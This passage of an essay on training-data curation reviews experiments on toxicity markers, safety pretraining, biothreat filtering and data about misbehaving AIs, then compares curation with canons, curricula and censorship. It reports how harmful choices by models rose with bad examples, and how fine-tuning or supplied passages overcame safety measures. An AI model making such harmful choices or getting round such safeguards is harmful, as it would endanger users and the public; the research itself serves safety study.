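where each *v* is a direction of length 1 and the maximum runs over all other concepts *j*. Suppose that toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical language. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical language, and its answers about medicine get worse. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with its neighbours, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it.

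The side effects in the larger models fit this account. With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan data scored 16 for toxicity and had a prediction loss of 2.65 on ordinary web text. The clean model needed strong steering to get down to 20, and its loss rose to 2.88. With strong steering, however, the 4chan model's loss was higher still, at 3.23.

Earlier work had found that a model can't easily avoid bad behaviour it doesn't recognise. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it but also worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality also made them worse at identifying toxic text, and they produced more of it.

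This may not fully explain the result with the badly behaved AIs, because timing also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added bad examples only in midtraining or at the very end, harmful choices rose to 67% and 74%. Post-training reduced them only to 42% and 43%, still worse than the ordinary model. The model with bad examples throughout was trained on the same midtraining documents, plus ten times as many before that, yet it made fewer harmful choices both before post-training (51%) and after it (21%).

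The difference existed before post-training began, so post-training alone can't explain it. The model with bad examples throughout even improved early in midtraining, while it was still training on text about misbehaving AIs, and the researchers don't know why. Repeating the runs would be a good first step. For now, the result is a reason not to assume that every bad example does harm, but it gives little support for adding more of them.

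A program can also detect most toxicity from a single sentence, and a model can learn to avoid offensive words. But a charming pirate who keeps his promises until the treasure is aboard can deceive people without using them.

### Marking the villain instead of deleting him

Developers can keep bad text in the corpus and label it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. A small program scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model learned to predict the text with its markers. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the "good" marker.

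The average toxicity of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting toxic documents also reduced toxicity, but marking them gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and keeping the model's general ability. Marking worked much less well when the markers appeared only in a short final stage of training.

In the earlier example of 700 honest and 300 villainous documents, suppose a classifier catches 270 of the villainous documents and wrongly flags none of the honest ones. If developers delete what it catches, 730 documents remain. In 30 of them, a villain answers "No" when asked whether people should keep their promises, so an ideal predictor gives that answer a probability of about 4%. If developers instead keep all 1,000 documents and mark them, the ideal predictor gives "No" the same probability after the "good" marker, so the two methods have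 the same effect on behaviour for this question.

But the model trained with markers has learned to predict "No" every time after the "bad" marker. When "No" appears in an unmarked document, it can also infer a 90% chance that the classifier would have flagged the document. Its training data kept the examples of villains and marked the flagged ones as bad, while the smaller corpus lost nine tenths of those examples and had no label for the rest.

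The four-year-old's father gives her a label of this kind when he reads the captain's lines, but not the whole book, in a nasty voice. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked much better than marking whole documents. One likely reason is that the captain's boast can then be marked "bad" and the girl's reply "good". A model trained on that page can learn how a decent person answers a villain, whereas a filter that deletes the whole document also removes the girl's reply.

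A marker is only as reliable as the person or program that assigns it. A program that looks for insults, for example, will mark the charming pirate as good. The marker also only separates two kinds of text, without making the model dislike either, so developers then have to ask for the right one.

### Rewriting what the villain said

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labeled web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 for potential harm and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with an explanation of the context. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with little more than a caption. In the rewritten version, a child asks her mother about the picture, and the mother explains what happened and why people did it.

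The researchers turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and the other person refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these conversations as short moral lessons. Finally, they scattered a warning tag through the harmful text, and when the model wrote, they discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

To test the models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers made harmful requests and counted how often the models complied. Ordinary safety training brought the rate close to zero for all of them. But after a little more training on school mathematics problems, much of the apparent safety disappeared, and the differences in pretraining showed:

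| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

Removing every risky page made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen a harmful request doesn't learn how to respond to one. The timing of the warning tags mattered, as it did in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. When Maini's team introduced the tags only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

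The steps in the table also changed how much of the text showed somebody refusing, so the moral reasoning in the lessons may have mattered less than the extra examples of refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models from this project and found that those trained on filtered text were not consistently more resistant to retraining than those trained on unfiltered text. Prompts full of bad examples could also still make the filtered models behave badly.

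### Deleting dangerous knowledge

Filtering works much better for keeping a model from knowing something. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They searched the data for a list of technical terms. For the later part of training, one version also used a classifier to restore harmless documents that the search had flagged. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage.

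The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder form of a test of related biology, which didn't show them the possible answers side by side. Their scores on other subjects barely changed. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the suppression but didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

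Deletion succeeded here but backfired with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because deletion affects knowledge and tendencies differently. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily reconstruct it. Rudeness and dishonesty require no special knowledge, and a model can pick them up almost anywhere.

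Replacing the missing facts with false ones didn't help. The researchers had a language model write misleading versions of the biology documents and added them to the later part of training. This often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them what an answer in this field looks like.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a similar approach on a far larger model in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data from the training of a model whose parameters it planned to publish. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), adds that Moonshot removed such material from its reinforcement learning tasks and wanted to keep the model's general programming skills. On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81%, compared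 with 90.5% for a version trained without the precaution, but still did better than its predecessor.

This is a much smaller reduction than in the biology experiment. One reason may be that the removal came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, so it would have kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned in pretraining. Hacking is also hard to separate from ordinary programming, because someone who can find bugs in order to fix them has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

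### Which sentences carry a lesson

These experiments change the documents a model reads but don't show which features of the writing make the difference. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features, such as moral vocabulary, by writing pairs of short passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature. One passage states that leaving an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft is a form of cruelty, while its match says it increases the risk of contamination. They then trained small models on either the 100 passages with a feature or the 100 without it.

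Each model faced 50 questions with two prepared answers, one favouring animal welfare and one acknowledging it but reaching another conclusion. The researchers measured

preference = average log *P*(token in welfare answer) − average log *P*(token in other answer)

The two answers used nearly the same vocabulary about animals, so a model couldn't raise its score just by becoming more familiar with those words.

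In a Llama model with one billion parameters, moral vocabulary raised the preference for the welfare answer by 0.17 compared with the neutral passages, which made each token of that answer about 19% more probable relative to the other answer. Confident claims, emotional words, value judgements and a sequence of events had similar effects, and severe harm and events in the present had smaller ones. Hedged language and concrete sensory detail lowered the preference, while the first person made no difference. In a Mistral model seven times as large, nine of the ten effects were in the same direction, but moral vocabulary added only 0.07 and the effect of confident claims almost vanished.

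Brazilek and Dunn advise people who write about animals to assert a position instead of describing a scene. The findings on moral vocabulary and sensory detail support this advice, but other results fit it less well. In their example of a confident passage, the writer states that sensors have confirmed where a trapped animal is but takes no position on how people should treat it. Both models also preferred the welfare answer in 48 of the 50 questions before this training. Most versions of the Llama model ended with a weaker preference than they started with, so some of the features that seemed to teach compassion only slowed its loss.

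### Exemplars, cautionary tales and shielding

The good AIs in the experiment by Tice and colleagues are the closest thing here to exemplars. But people usually hope that a child will apply a story's lesson in very different situations. A child who reads about the girl in the pirate story keeping her word on a ship is supposed to keep her own word in a playground. The documents that worked so well, by contrast, closely resembled the test. Even the held-out scenarios covered the same sort of danger in the same two-option format, and the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all of them.

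Stories that were further from the test worked much worse than the short, direct documents. The researchers rewrote old novels to include an admirable AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a steadfast AI companion. They also tried original stories about a virtuous character in many settings. Much of the text in these stories is scenery and plot, and small models may not be able to generalize from stories about kindness on a raft to questions about honesty toward one's successor. The direct documents may also have done well mainly because they resembled the test questions.

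People seem to respond to stories differently from the models in these experiments, which apparently learned more from text that spelled out what an AI does and why. Brazilek and Dunn cite research in which absorption in a concrete story changed readers' attitudes more than direct argument did. A child listening to her father may learn from how she feels about the girl as well as from what the girl does.

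The marked sentences and rewritten pages are closer to cautionary tales, since all of them keep the villain and add a judgement on him. The judgement affects children and models for different reasons. A warning works on a child partly because she already dislikes being cheated or thrown off a ship. A model learns to predict the marker along with the rest of the text, and the marker affects its behaviour because developers later ask for text of the good kind. If somebody asked for the bad kind, the same training would help the model produce it.

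The best order for introducing bad examples may also differ between children and language models. Parents usually shield small children from the worst villains until they have some sense of right and wrong. In the one experiment that varied the timing, the model trained on text about bad AIs from the start behaved better than the models that got such text only near the end. Each model was trained only once and tested on choosing between two sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how a model hundreds of times larger would behave during a long task with real tools.

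Shielding seems to work best for models at the task parents also rely on it for most, keeping dangerous instructions out of reach. In both cases, it can fail because somebody else may supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered biology models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about the subject that had been filtered out of their training data. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the passage, but it failed when the researchers combined the passage with retraining.

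## Central curation compared with canons, curricula and censorship

When a few developers drop a book from a corpus, they decide for everyone who later consults the model, whereas a parent who keeps the same book from a child decides for one household, and the family next door may have a copy. Researchers in cultural evolution use the term one-to-many transmission for the general situation in which many people learn from one person, such as a teacher.

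### When everyone copies the same teacher

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman included teachers and pupils in the mathematical models of their 1981 book on cultural transmission. According to *Distribution and Transmission of Medicinal Plant Knowledge in the Andean Highlands* (Mathez-Stiefel and Vandebroek, 2011), this work led to the prediction that when a group has one teacher, its culture changes faster than under any other arrangement and its members differ little from each other.

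In *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011) confirmed the uniformity but not the speed. In their model, every newcomer to a group copies the current teacher, and when the teacher dies, a randomly chosen survivor takes over. In a group of 25, a new practice has a 52% chance of eventually replacing the old one if the teacher invents it, and a 2% chance if anyone else does. Under random copying, the chance is 4% whoever invents it.

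Suppose each of the 25 has one new idea per generation. The teacher's idea contributes 0.52 lasting changes on average, and the other 24 ideas contribute 24 × 0.02, or 0.48. That makes one lasting change per generation, exactly as under random copying (25 × 0.04). In general, the rate is

*R* = [*u*ₜ(*N* + 1) + *u*ₒ(*N* − 1)] / 2*N*

where *N* is the size of the group, *u*ₜ is how often the teacher innovates and *u*ₒ is how often each other person does. A teacher twice as inventive as everyone else raises the rate only to 1.52. What does speed up is the spread of the ideas that succeed. A teacher's idea that takes over does so in about four generations on average, compared with 24 under random copying.

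This assumes that new practices are neither better nor worse than old ones. Seki and Ihara (2012), in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, dropped that assumption and let people be more or less likely to keep a new practice than the old one. The table gives the average chance that a new practice takes over a group of 25:

| New practices are usually | Random copying | One teacher |
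|---|---|---|
| Easier to keep than the old | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Harder to keep than the old | 2.4% | 2.9% |

So a single teacher holds back good ideas and slightly helps bad ones. A good idea usually occurs to someone whom nobody copies, while newcomers take up a teacher's bad idea along with everything else. (Harder to keep need not mean bad. Seki and Ihara give the example of a finely decorated tool, which takes more work than a plain one.)

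Having several teachers instead of one preserves variety only in proportion to their number. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) shows that if 1,000 people all copy the same ten, chance eliminates practices as fast as it would in a village of ten. But when people copy their neighbours, rare practices survive in one corner of the village, and the whole village keeps more variety than if anyone could copy anyone.

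A language model resembles the teacher in these models, and its developers choose what it learns and when to replace it. But a language model has learned from millions of writers, so an unknown farmer's good idea can reach everyone else through the training corpus, which it can't do in these models. The idea can't spread this way if a filter removes the farmer's page from the corpus.

Consulting models may not make people uniform, for two other reasons. First, a language model can give different people different answers, unlike the teacher in the theory, who has one practice. But models often give much the same answer, and Sourati and colleagues worry that people then absorb the narrower range into their own writing. Second, people also learn from other sources. *The role of schools as an opportunity for transmission of local knowledge*, a field study in Brazil, found that teachers were an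 important source of knowledge about useful plants. Yet what people knew varied a great deal, and only six species came up in more than ten interviews. The researchers attribute this variation to learning from parents, but add that teachers may have become an important source only recently, and that interviewing only in schools may have exaggerated their importance.

Who does the choosing also matters. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, contrast conformist copying, where the learner decides what to take from the group, with concerted transmission, where the group decides what the learner needs. In concerted transmission, for example, everyone nearby makes sounds of disgust if a child refuses to share food. Corpus curation is closer to concerted transmission, except that only a handful of people decide. Larger societies usually leave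 such decisions to institutions. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes how schools, journals and courts filter and authorise some variants over others, and sees language models as a newer, automated filter.

### Canons and the books a model knows

A canon is the works that a community treats as worth reading and passing on. Guillory (1993), in *Cultural Capital*, argues that disputes about the literary canon should focus less on which social groups the books represent and more on how schools distribute cultural capital, the knowledge and tastes that bring social advantage.

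U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Allegories of Multiculturalism* (2013) describes Guillory's argument in detail. Guillory calls the canon imaginary because nobody has read all of it or seen an agreed list of it. The syllabus does exist, and a teacher makes it by selecting a few books. Guillory denies that leaving a book off the syllabus is like excluding a person from society, or that choosing a text means choosing its values. Students can read Homer without adopting the outlook of his warriors, and what they take from him depends a good deal on their level of study.

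A corpus is a canon in a more literal sense, because it is a complete list of texts, its developers hold a copy, and the model trains on what is in it. A teacher can interpret Homer for a class, but a model in pretraining gets only the text unless developers add markers or commentary. Choosing texts may therefore come closer to choosing values for a model than for a class. The experiment in which 1% of extra text about well-behaved AIs changed a model's choices also suggests this.

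If schools make canons and models learn them, models should have memorized the books that schools teach. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested which novels GPT-4 had memorized. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, removed the one name in each passage and asked the model to supply it. The passages contained almost no clues to the name. One of the researchers tried the task and got none right, and always answering "Mary" would have scored 0.6%.

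| Works of fiction | Names GPT-4 supplied correctly |
|---|---|
| Published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* scored 98%, the first Harry Potter book 76% and *The Scarlet Letter*, which is often taught in American schools, 74%. *Treasure Island* scored 49%, which suggests that its text appeared several times in the model's training data.

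The classics fit Guillory's account, but the rest of the table doesn't. GPT-4 scored slightly lower on critics' favourites than on bestsellers, and far lower than on science fiction and fantasy. The number of copies on the web predicts the scores better. For books published before 1928, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results for sample phrases was 0.74, and for later books it was 0.37. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the copies and the scores. Copyright probably matters too, since anyone may post the whole of *Alice*. If so, the date a book's copyright expires has helped to shape the model's canon, though teachers wouldn't use that date to choose books for a syllabus.

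A model might know the plot of a prize-winning novel without being able to quote it. But the books GPT-4 had memorised did influence its other answers. When it got a name wrong, it tended to offer one from those books, and it was also better at dating them. Memorisation remains uneven in some later models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *1984* almost completely, though it had not memorised most of the books in the study.

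### Curricula and the learner's benefit

A curriculum is material that somebody selects and puts in order for a learner's benefit. Midtraining fits the selection and ordering parts of this definition well, since developers pick its text carefully and put it late in training.

Schools teach algebra partly because students may need it. Developers train a model on mathematics because they want a product that can do mathematics, and it is harder to see how the model itself benefits. The people who stand to gain or lose from the developers' choice are the users, who have no say in it.

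*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) shows that cultural content, such as festivals, food, social norms and political preferences, tends to become rarer as the text becomes more specialised. A language model tagged 5.6 million examples and found such content in 65% of a sample of multilingual web pages, but in 12% of the requests in the example conversations for Olmo 3, 18% of the requests in a collection of rated answers, and under 1% of a collection of reasoning problems.

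Much of the fall comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics made up 42% of the sampled conversations and less than 0.1% of the web pages. But the share also fell within subjects, from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts. The comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat, because Sahu and colleagues tagged whole web pages but only the users' side of the later material, which left less text where culture could appear. Their web sample also greatly overrepresented small languages, and human reviewers often disagreed about what counted as cultural.

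These later collections belong to post-training, but midtraining leans towards the same subjects. The narrowing isn't inevitable. Volunteers from many countries wrote the Aya collection of example requests and answers, and 68% of its requests had cultural content, a slightly higher share than among the web pages.

School curricula also differ from one another. Guillory points out that school systems sort pupils by class, so the "national" culture that universities teach reaches only those who get in. That is unfair, but it means that people in the same country follow many different courses of reading. Everyone who uses a particular language model, by contrast, relies on the same selection of training text.

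### Censorship and what it leaves behind

Censorship means excluding material to keep ideas from an audience. Without that purpose in the definition, every syllabus would count as censorship, because each leaves out nearly every book ever written.

A well-known case of exclusion without that purpose is C4, a large collection of web text that Google built to train its T5 model. One filter removed every page containing any word from a public list of obscene words and slurs. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Only about 31% of the excluded pages they sampled fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were among the most likely to be removed. The researchers also read 50 excluded pages containing the word "gay" and found that 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

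The list also removed documents in some dialects at much higher rates than others. It excluded 42% of the documents that a dialect detector classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. This could happen without anyone at Google intending it, because the filter treated a word the same way whether it was an insult from a stranger or a greeting among friends.

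China's rules for training text do have that purpose. Under its national standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025), developers should sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. They must also filter out such content even from the sources they keep. Unlawful content includes obscenity and the promotion of terrorism, but also anything the authorities regard as subverting state power or damaging the nation's honour. A developer who applies the standard faithfully to a foreign newspaper's archive may therefore have to leave out the whole archive, including articles that are neither unlawful nor harmful.

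Governments can influence a corpus without instructing its developers. Suppose people in a country publish 60 articles that praise a farming policy and 40 that criticise it, and censors then delete 30 of the critical ones. A developer abroad who collects everything that remains will have 60 favourable articles and 10 critical ones. An ideal predictor trained on them will praise the policy about 86% of the time, even though the developer favoured neither side.

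Research by Hannah Waight and colleagues suggests that this happens. They found text from China's state-coordinated media in a large open web collection, and a model they trained further on such text answered questions about the Chinese government more favourably. State media outlets often print the same article, so removing duplicates should reduce the effect, but it would not restore articles that censors had deleted.

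### Three hard cases

In practice, exclusions often combine features of canons, curricula and censorship. It helps to ask who decides, whether they decide in public, whether the text remains available elsewhere and whether anyone can appeal.

| Excluded text | Who decides | In public? | Available elsewhere? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for biological weapons | The developers | Usually only in outline | Partly, in specialist literature | None |
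| Slurs, along with writing by the people they target | Developers who adopt a word list | Yes, for C4 | Yes, on the web | None, but others can rebuild the corpus |
| A dialect that scores as low quality | Whoever picks the classifier's examples of good text | Rarely | Yes, on the web and in speech | None, and its speakers are unlikely to know |

Removing instructions for biological weapons is censorship by the definition above, because it is meant to keep the knowledge from some of the model's users. It is also the easiest of the three to defend, because it withholds a technique rather than an opinion, and one success by a malicious user could kill a great many people. Calling it censorship is still useful because it prompts the questions people ask of censors, such as how much harmless biology was also removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit that loss by restoring harmless documents.

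The word list resembles a school curriculum's rule against swearing. A teacher applying that rule would probably still let the class read a memoir in which the author recalls an insult. A filter that removes a whole page because of one word can't make that exception, so the training data loses the author's account of the insult but may still contain the insult, respelled, from another site. Marking or removing single sentences would do less damage.

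Dropping a dialect from the training data is closest to canon formation, because it rests on a judgement about whose writing deserves to last. Quality classifiers can favour some people's writing without anyone intending it, much as they gave higher scores to high school newspapers from richer areas. Schools that teach only the standard language can argue that their pupils will need it, but this argument doesn't apply to a language model. The harm falls on people who write to the model in the dialect, because it is worse at predicting their text and probably at understanding what they mean.

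In all three cases, the text may remain on the web, but that is of little use to someone who asks a model and doesn't know the text exists. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away but has nobody to ask to reconsider if the site is rejected.

### Whether anyone can check

A serious defence of central curation is that its filters can be inspected and reversed. Somebody chose each filter deliberately, and it is stored in a file that other people can read and the developers can remove. People rarely know why they trust someone, and they couldn't give others their reasons to inspect. Nor can anyone recreate a village without the influence of prestige to see what difference it made. Dodge and colleagues could count what the word list had removed from C4 and release a version made without it.

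This defence depends on developers publishing their choices and on somebody acting on what they find there. The Allen Institute and the K2 Team publish enough for outsiders to repeat most of their choices, but developers of the leading commercial models generally describe their training text in a few sentences, using broad categories such as public web pages and licensed data. To work out which books GPT-4 had memorised, Chang and colleagues had to ask it and ChatGPT tens of thousands of questions, at a cost of about $400. They argue for open models whose training data is known. Reversing a filtering choice also takes longer than deleting a file, because models already trained with the filter keep its effects.

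Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers who release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content, using a template that covers the main collections and the most heavily used web domains. A California law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level description of their datasets, including whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, which comes closer to disclosing curation. Neither law makes a developer publish the documents, the classifier or a list of what the classifier rejected, so a home inspector could not use either to find out whether a model's developers had dropped her page. Sahu and colleagues note that even the documentation of open datasets seldom records which cultures the text describes.

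Summaries can also be wrong. Google used a collection called BookCorpus to train BERT, an early language model. The collection's makers described it as free books by authors who had not yet been published. Chang and colleagues noticed that BERT correctly filled in missing names from *Fifty Shades of Grey* 13% of the time but scored close to zero on every other book they tested. They then found the novel in a public copy of the collection, along with Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*.
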